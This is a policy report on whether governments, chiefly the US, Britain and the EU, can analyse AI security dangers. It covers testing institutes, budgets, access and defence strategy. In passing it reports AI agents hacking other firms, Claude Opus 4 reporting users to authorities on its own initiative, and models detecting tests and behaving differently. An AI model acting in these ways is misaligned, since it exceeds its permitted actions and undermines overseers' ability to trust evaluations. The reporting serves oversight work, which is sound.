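# Whether governments are willing and able to analyse the security dangers of AI

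## What it takes for a government to analyse an AI danger

Governments have to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) threatens national security, for example whether a new system would help an attacker break into a power company's network or help a small group make a pathogen. Analysing such a danger means finding out what a system can do, who might misuse it or lose control of it, and how much harm would follow. Most of the public evidence on how well governments do this comes from the United States and Britain, and its findings may not hold elsewhere.

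The work is hard mainly because private companies hold most of the expertise and computing power it requires. American government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons, so the state employed the people who understood them, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems. In November 2025 *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, called this "a public problem in private hands". By its figures, private firms own almost 94 per cent of the AI computing power in the United States, and the people who best understand how the systems work and fail are mostly employed by the firms that make them.

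Governments can contribute intelligence on hostile states and groups, secret facts about weapons, and the legal power to act. A company testing whether its own AI system would help someone build a nuclear bomb cannot fully judge the system's answers, because the facts needed to do so are classified. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has therefore worked on this since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, also argues that only the federal government can coordinate classified threat assessments and test comprehensively for abilities that matter to national security.

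### Models, tests and dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the category changes as the technology advances. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report co-led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. What a government learned about last year's frontier models may therefore be of little help in understanding this year's.

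An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is a more open-ended kind of evaluation, in which people act as adversaries and look for ways around a model's safeguards. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model to the public. Developers usually describe their own tests in a system card, a report published with the model. Some governments have set up testing institutes, whose main work is to evaluate frontier models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration formed out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

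Four dangers come up repeatedly. The cyber danger is that a model finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributing experts, cites analyses in which AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. The chemical and biological danger is that a model supplies the expertise a would-be weapon-maker lacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out in pre-deployment tests.

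Military failure means that armed forces rely on an AI system that errs when it matters. Diplomacy has a similar problem. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), foreign policy outcomes depend on so many interacting parties that it is often impossible to check a system's results in advance. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Regulators have begun to deal with this danger. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October 2026 the European Union's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had hacked other firms.

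### Four requirements of ability

A government is able to analyse such dangers if it has four things:

1. Access: its analysts can examine the model itself, freely enough to find out what it can do.
2. Skill: they can design the tests, run them and tell what the results mean.
3. Independence: the people under assessment cannot steer the result.
4. A route to the decision: the finding reaches someone with the power to act, while there is still time to act on it.

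Access to frontier models is the hardest requirement for governments to meet on their own. Developing such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost grows by a factor of about 3.5 each year, so few states could build a comparable model just to study it. Leading developers also keep internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell, so an analyst who tests only the public product misses the developer's most capable systems.

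The depth of access also varies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers proposals ranging from letting outsiders query a model through a controlled interface to letting them check its internal parameters in a secure facility. Companies have reasons to limit access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives several, including the risk of leaking trade secrets, the risk that evaluators will carry know-how from one company to the next, and a shortage of staff to set up the safeguards that deeper access needs.

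As of late 2025, the US government's access to AI models depended on the companies' consent. Egan and colleagues judged that the voluntary agreements had worked so far, but that the companies' engagement was uneven and could end. Lawyers had reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess its models for weapons dangers, because a bad finding might lead to liability or regulation. Companies also risk public criticism when they disclose problems. Anthropic was criticised for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or the press. Later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models, whose developers had not disclosed it.

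States without a leading developer depend on foreign firms, and on those firms' governments, for access to leading models. The United States produced 64.5 per cent of the notable models of 2024, China 24.2 per cent, and all other countries about 11 per cent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises such states to treat access as a strategic dependency, negotiate continued access with other governments, and pool resources with other small states.

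Access to an AI system is of little use to a government that lacks the skill to analyse it. Bank regulators had a similar problem under Basel II, a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Large banks disclosed their internal risk models to regulators, as the rules required. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), the regulators mostly lacked the technical capacity to tell whether those models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis.

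People who analyse AI need the skill to judge how little a reassuring test may prove. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, its instructions and the tools the model may use, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the danger is low. Skilled people also need computing hardware. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 advanced AI chips for its classified network. Its chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, no one else in the Defense Department had as many on such networks. Commercial data centres were using tens of thousands of the same chip at the time.

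People disagree about whether a government needs all this skill in-house. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors because most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace. It says governments should instead set standards for auditors, accredit them and punish negligence. Governments would then need less expertise of their own, but they would still need enough to recognise a bad audit, which is the Basel problem again. A private auditor without security clearance (official permission to see classified information) also cannot judge a result that depends on secret facts.

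A government needs independence from AI companies as well as access to their models, and the two can conflict. A testing institute that publishes a harsh finding about a company may need that company's goodwill to see its next model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies this dependence on privileged access as a threat to outside scrutiny generally, and includes a proposal to give good-faith evaluators legal protection against lawsuits and account suspensions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, argues for independent assessment so that people with a commercial interest are not the only ones who control and see the evaluations. A government's own use of AI can also compromise its independence, because a ministry that has built its work around one supplier's model will find it awkward to conclude that the model is unsafe.

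How a finding reaches the people who decide what to do about it gets the least attention, perhaps because it looks like mere administration. In the EU the route is short, because the European Commission can both test models and act on the results. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In Washington the route is longer. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to cabinet secretaries and the leaders of the relevant committees in Congress. Even a quarterly report may be slow for a technology that improves month by month.

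### Willingness, and what a test is worth

Willingness is a separate matter. It is the readiness to commission analysis, pay for it, hear it and let it change a decision.

The European Union, though not a single state, shows that a government can be willing to analyse an AI danger but unable to do so. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US export order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, from Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, while some early corporate testers kept their access. The EU clearly wanted to examine the model, and *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes its negotiations for access. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September, three months after selected partners, according to *The EU got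 access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026).

The AI Office, a different EU body, gained the legal power to demand access to AI models from 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that was to evaluate the models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The law had given the office access, at least on paper, but it was unclear whether the office had the skill to analyse the models.

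The opposite case is a government that could find out about a danger but would rather not act on the answer, and it is harder to spot from outside. Decision theory helps describe this case through the value of information, which is how much a test improves the expected result of a decision. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

An official must decide whether a company may release a model that has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and releasing a safe one causes none. Delay prevents the harm but causes a loss of 20 units whether or not the model is dangerous. Without further information, the expected loss from release is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, which is less than the 20 units from delay, so the official should allow the release.

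Now add a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100 such models, the results would on average be these:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | Delay |
| Cleared | 2 | 81 | Release |

A flagged model has an 8 in 17 chance, about 47 per cent, of being dangerous. Releasing it would lead to an average loss of 47, so delaying it, for a loss of 20, is better. Out of 100 models, an official who follows the test delays 17 and releases 83, two of them dangerous, for an average loss of (17 × 20 + 2 × 100) / 100 = 5.4. The test cuts the expected loss from 10 to 5.4, so it is worth 4.6.

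The test is worth nothing to an official who would release the model whatever the result, because the expected loss would stay at 10 even if the test were perfect.

Such an official need not be cynical. Someone who puts the initial chance of danger at 2 per cent should, by the same arithmetic, release even a flagged model, because the flag raises the chance only to about 14 per cent. So should someone who counts delay as a loss of more than 47, perhaps because the blame for holding up an industry is immediate and the blame for an accident is remote. A poor test can lead even a willing official to release a flagged model. If the test caught only 20 per cent of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, a flag would mean an 18 per cent chance of danger, and release would still have the lower expected loss. An observer who sees only the release therefore cannot tell whether the official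 ignored the test because of low willingness, honest disbelief or the test's poor quality.

The example also leaves out that a finding can inform decisions other than whether to release a model. Egan and colleagues point out that many of the most important responses lie outside AI, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure or preparing for biological attack, and that these take time. They add that abilities that first appear in frontier models soon appear in cheaper or freely downloadable ones. A government that would never block a release might still benefit considerably from the warning.

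### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers both ability and willingness. Institutional records, such as budgets, staff numbers and legal powers, are the easiest evidence to compare, but a budget does not measure skill. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information as of August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 40 per cent had them for red-teaming and similar tests. This gap between rules and technical work is informative, especially because the sample extends well beyond the United States and Britain. However, the assessment excludes military AI and, because it relies on public information, will miss whatever security services do in secret.

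Official documents record what a government intended, or wanted to appear to intend, but they may never have changed anyone's work. The tests that governments run are the most direct evidence of their skill, though the public sees only the results that officials and companies choose to release. Surveys record officials' opinions, including those about their own competence, and often rely on a convenience sample, meaning the respondents researchers could reach, who may differ from other officials. Experiments and crisis exercises let researchers watch people make choices, but the setting is artificial and nobody's career or country is at stake.

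Records of actual decisions come closest to showing whether governments are willing to analyse a danger, especially when a finding went against what the decision-maker already wanted. Few such records exist, secrecy hides part of the reasoning, and any single episode may be untypical. Studies of the obstacles inside government can explain why analysis fails, but many come from organisations that are promoting a particular remedy. For instance, both American think-tank reports above recommend more funding for CAISI.

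## Money, staff and authority of the government testing institutes

The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, but its testing institute, CAISI, is much smaller than Britain's AISI. In 2026 AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. The EU's AI Office can, but it has only a small team to evaluate them.

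| | CAISI (US) | AISI (Britain) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in 2026 | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | 36 in the unit for evaluating models |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, with priority access | Legal right to demand it |
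| Power over developers | None | None | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal of a model |
| Place in government | In a standards agency of the Commerce Department | In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | In the European Commission |

### Budgets

People cite $10 million, $15 million and $55 million as CAISI's annual budget, but these figures cover different things. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. It had given the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

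The $15 million figure includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. CAISI received the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and on that schedule it ended with fiscal 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts the loan as part of CAISI's budget but notes that its purpose was narrower than CAISI's present mandate. The loan was for testing models with both civilian and military uses and for helping federal agencies adopt AI securely.

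The $55 million is for AI work across the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending. CAISI's $10 million comes out of that sum and was about half of one per cent of NIST's total budget of $1.85 billion. IFP describes the $10 million as a maximum, so NIST could apparently have met Congress's direction on AI while spending less than that on CAISI.

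President Trump's request for fiscal 2027 was larger, at $27 million for CAISI. Of this, $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos, so the administration was willing to pay more for analysis even before the alarm of mid-2026.

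AISI's budget can be estimated from two published comparisons with CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer's ratio of "almost six times" uses $15 million for CAISI, which implies a little under $90 million. Whether the loan is counted explains most of the difference between the two ratios.

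IFP also calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, because US federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so AISI's $80–90 million would scale up to about $350 million. IFP may have used a larger figure for AISI or a narrower measure of British spending. Even $350 million is more than 20 times what CAISI had.

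OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI over a year of 250 working days, so CAISI's $10 million would cover the AI use of about 17 such researchers and leave nothing for salaries. This comparison somewhat overstates CAISI's disadvantage, because OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models and testing a finished model probably takes less AI than developing the next one. But finding the limits of a model that works for hours on a task requires long, expensive trials, and CAISI's budget restricts how many it can run.

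### Staff

IFP estimates that staff account for most of a testing institute's spending. A technical employee paid $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers more than the ordinary scale allows to compete with industry.

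Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because private firms pay them much more. FedScoop reports that he wanted CAISI to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". Temporary staff would arrive with recent knowledge of how developers work, which permanent civil servants soon lose. But a tester who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason not to offend it.

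CAISI has hired good people despite its small budget. Transformer reports that observers widely credit it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI and became CAISI's head of AI safety. The volume of work is more likely to be the problem, since a few dozen people can evaluate some models well but not every important release. According to IFP, evaluators have to try different tools and instructions to draw out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty.

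The AI Security Institute advertises more than 100 technical staff on its website, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It also says its unusual structure lets it operate like a startup inside government. Both claims come from a recruitment pitch, so the second deserves some caution, but the headcount is consistent with Transformer's comparison.

### Legal powers and place in government

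CAISI's authority comes from instructions by the Commerce Secretary and the White House. No statute sets out its responsibilities, and according to Transformer, neither federal agencies nor AI developers have a legal duty to listen to it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, gave CAISI a long list of tasks, but IFP notes that the plan only says what agencies "should" do and does not bind them.

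AISI has no regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence over its own government, because it supplies findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency. Personal ties also help. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. Such influence can be quick and effective, but may not survive a change of prime minister.

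The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, it may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer is obeying the law. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. The office may demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

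Developers' duties under the act began on 2 August 2025 for new general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The act excludes AI systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves national security to the member states. So the testing body with the strongest legal right to access models has no general remit to assess how they affect a country's defence.

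An institute's budget does not necessarily reflect the size of its country. Canada, with about an eighth of the US population, set aside C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI safety institute in its 2024 federal budget. That is around US$7 million a year, not far short of CAISI's appropriation.

China is harder to compare because its counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing organisations. Chinese research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, launched it in February 2025. The members hold most of the money and employ the researchers, so any budget for the association would be a poor measure of China's spending on testing. Legal authority lies with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the security assessments that China's 2023 rules on generative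 AI require for services that could sway public opinion. These assessments give the state influence over services before release, but much of their content is political and does not concern the dangers that CAISI and AISI test for.

### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to the conservative news site The Daily Signal. The institute soon ran a joint pre-deployment test with AISI. Leading American developers agreed to voluntarily share details of their models with it.

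Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that he would turn the institute into CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But his plan for CAISI kept much of the old institute's testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, and look for hidden flaws in foreign models. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and his examples included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but did not include loss of control.

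Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government and gave it the job of defending American technology against what he called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Helping the industry while testing it independently worsens the conflict between access and independence, although an organisation can do both, as aviation regulators have long tried to.

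Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. The removal is one of the clearer signs that hiring skilled people can conflict with hiring people the government trusts politically. Much of the expertise is inside a few companies, so a government that distrusts a developer's former employees loses many of its potential recruits.

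Chris Fall replaced Burns. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which updated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, do other research with the developers and test in classified settings. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

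Developers also frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. This access is valuable because a model with its safeguards in place may refuse to help with a cyberattack. A tester who sees only refusals learns that the safeguards held on that occasion, but not how much the model could help an attacker who bypassed them or stole the model.

Experts from other agencies can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Its members give CAISI regular feedback, and evaluators from across government may join the tests. This partly makes up for CAISI's small size, because a few testers at a standards agency can draw on weapons scientists or cyber specialists employed elsewhere. It also helps findings reach the agencies that would have to act on them, although taking part does not oblige an agency to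 act.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements, without explanation. This made it harder for outsiders to know the terms on which the government was getting access. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models that summer.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave important testing work to other bodies. According to a letter from Republican senator Budd (2026) to two senior White House officials, the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They were also to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share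 the results with developers and researchers.

The order also called for a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Some officials thought the order handed a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. One argument for the change is that the NSA has cyber expertise and secret intelligence that a civilian standards agency lacks. The White House finalised the scheme in August but kept it private, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports, so outsiders have had little chance to judge it.

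CAISI played only a peripheral part when the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in mid-June. Fall's resignation as CAISI's director became public on 20 July. He had held the post for about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST then became acting director while keeping his own job.

By mid-October CAISI had been renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The president chose the term for the whole executive branch, so the new name is weak evidence about CAISI's duties.

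### What CAISI stopped publishing

The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST's website carries several pieces of CAISI's work published after the reported halt, some of them before the AP story. The discrepancy arises from what officials told CAISI to stop.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The pause therefore applied to one type of publication, which the Associated Press described as reports on how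 safely certain AI systems performed.

Some of those reports reappeared. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page evaluation of a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, but CAISI may have put it online later, which would help explain why members of Congress were asking in August why the reports had stopped. NIST also lists a joint piece of work with AISI and an item on GLM-5.3, a successor that Z.ai released on 14 August.

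The other new items are guidance documents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, gives developers ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions without being told to. Its advice includes monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The guidance addresses loss of control, which Lutnick had left out of his examples of demonstrable risks the year before. In November CAISI released a draft on how to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

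By December 2026, CAISI was again publishing evaluations of Chinese models, along with guidance on methods. There is no sign on NIST's list that CAISI had resumed publishing reports under its own name on models from American companies. Such reports were rare even before June. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but NIST's list includes only a few from before the pause, mostly concerning the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

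The public hears from CAISI mainly about the weaknesses of foreign competitors, and there is an innocent explanation for this. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so a report on it reveals no trade secrets, while a developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model will expect some confidentiality. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could also help criminals. Budd, who asked the White House to let CAISI publish as far as possible, praised the institute for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also argued that open findings help outside researchers, a benefit that would apply equally to findings about American models.

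### Reporting to the White House

According to the November story, officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. The story cites two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. The terms of the arrangement are not public, including whether the office sees results first or can change them.

Critics quoted in the story worry that the White House will politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In particular, they fear officials might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

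The hopeful reading has some merit, because CAISI's most obvious weakness in June was that decision-makers could ignore it. Fall was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic models' abilities, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. A direct line to the White House might have helped. Extra money was still only a hope in November, when the Associated Press reported that CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year.

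CAISI had little independence left to lose. It still formally answered to the Commerce Department when the White House removed Burns and when officials told it to stop publishing model reviews, so informal reporting may only acknowledge who was already in charge. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered CAISI's findings, but an altered finding in an unpublished report would be very hard to detect.

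AISI's example suggests that closeness to political leaders is not necessarily a problem. One of its senior staff advises the prime minister, but it still publishes technical results, including a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. Outside experts can check that work and object if it seems wrong. CAISI's position would be more worrying if it reported to the White House and kept its assessments of American models private, because only people with a political interest in the findings would know them.

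### What budgets and appointments can show

Budgets are fairly good evidence of a government's priorities. Congress held CAISI's appropriation at $10 million for three years while AI models improved enormously, which a government seriously worried about those models would be unlikely to do. The $27 million request suggests that the administration's view was changing, though a request provides no money until Congress approves it. CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In the eight months from April to November 2026, it had one director for four days, another for about three months, and then an acting head with a second job. Such turnover may make it difficult for staff to plan long projects or resist pressure, and developers may wonder who will be handling their secrets next year.

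Neither kind of record measures the quality of the analysis. Ten excellent researchers with a small budget and unrestricted access to a model could learn more about it than a hundred with a larger budget who see only the public version. Transformer observes that developers, in their reports on recent models, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. AISI's larger staff may explain the difference, but CAISI may also have passed on its findings privately.

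The sixfold gap between AISI and CAISI also describes only the two institutes, not their countries as a whole. A good deal of American work on AI dangers is done in the weapons laboratories, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The June order moved more of it there by giving the NSA, which does not publish its budget, a leading part in classified testing.

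## What defence and intelligence bodies have written, staffed and cut

In 2026 American defence and intelligence officials wrote mostly about losing an AI race to China and about depending on suppliers, and much less about AI systems that fail or escape human control. Congress asked for more analysis of those dangers than the administration did, but set deadlines that run to 2028. The Pentagon had halved the office that independently tests its weapons, and most posts in the office that oversees the responsible use of AI were empty.

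### The intelligence agencies' threat assessment

The law requires US intelligence agencies to report every year on worldwide threats. In the March 2026 public report, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI about one page out of 34. AI was still more prominent than before, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Most of the page concerns competition. The agencies wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that China aims to take that lead by 2030.

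The agencies wrote two sentences on the page about human control. In one, they called it essential that humans keep control of the machines. In the other, they wrote that military and intelligence uses of AI carry risks from autonomy, which engineers should reduce before widespread deployment. They did not describe how people might lose control or how likely that was. Elsewhere in the report, they used words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" in their judgements about drug gangs, Russian missiles and Taiwan. The AI section has no such estimates, so its remarks on control are closer to advice than to analysis.

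The agencies also left AI out where a reader might expect it. They discussed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without mentioning AI, and their list of technologies that could lead to new biological threats includes gene editing and synthetic biology but not AI. The AI page has only a brief remark that the technology could aid weapons design and influence cyber operations. Defense One also noted that the report does not cover disinformation.

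This is partly because the agencies used information available up to 14 March, before Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. But AI companies had already reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their tools.

The agencies' job probably explains more. They mainly study foreigners, and American companies build most of the leading models, so they don't usually study dangers that begin with an American model. The report also concentrates on the coming year, and the agencies offer policymakers more in classified briefings. The National Interest (2026) judged the report sharper than the intelligence analysis in that year's national security and defence strategies, but complained that the agencies hedged about specific cyber operations already under way.

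### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January. It commits the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ordered seven fast projects, including one to run a competition for new ways of fighting with and against AI, and one to develop AI agents that support commanders from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He also wanted all three million military and civilian staff to have access to leading commercial models.

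Hegseth was unusually direct in the strategy about the risk he would accept, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

Several of his orders follow from that judgement:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
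- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Officials must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions.

The strategy mentions test and evaluation only once, in a list of "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and hiring. Hegseth set no target for how often a system may err. He did ask for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. He seems to have thought that soldiers would learn more from using a system than from a long trial beforehand. The strategy's classified annexes may contain stricter rules.

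### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from careful governance to speed of adoption. Nguyen and Horowitz give a milder account in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the safeguards.

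The text partly supports the milder reading. Trump required that AI systems in national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined each term. Controllability, for example, means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. He ordered agencies to prioritise research on these qualities. He also gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. A separate plan for computing facilities was to include a test range, if Congress provided the money.

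But much of what the memorandum calls "AI security" is about protecting AI systems from people. Trump defined it as keeping the technology confidential, intact and available. That covers a spy who steals a model or an enemy who corrupts its data, but not a model that helps a terrorist. He told the DNI to study foreign AI technologies. The memorandum therefore did not fill the gap in the threat assessment, at least in its public part. Trump also promised a classified annex within 90 days.

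Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to stop a supplier from switching off a system in wartime. But a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a model will also need approval before fixing it. The government's own monitoring will therefore matter more, because officials will have to understand the flaw well enough to decide quickly.

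### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, Congress's annual defence policy law, created two bodies inside the Pentagon to analyse AI.

The more far-sighted of them is a steering committee. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the U.S. Congress told it to prepare for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence. Lawfare notes that the law does not define this term, which commonly means AI that could do most jobs that require human thinking. The committee must forecast how AI will develop, study what adversaries may do with it, and consider how commanders could override it. This comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the public threat assessment.

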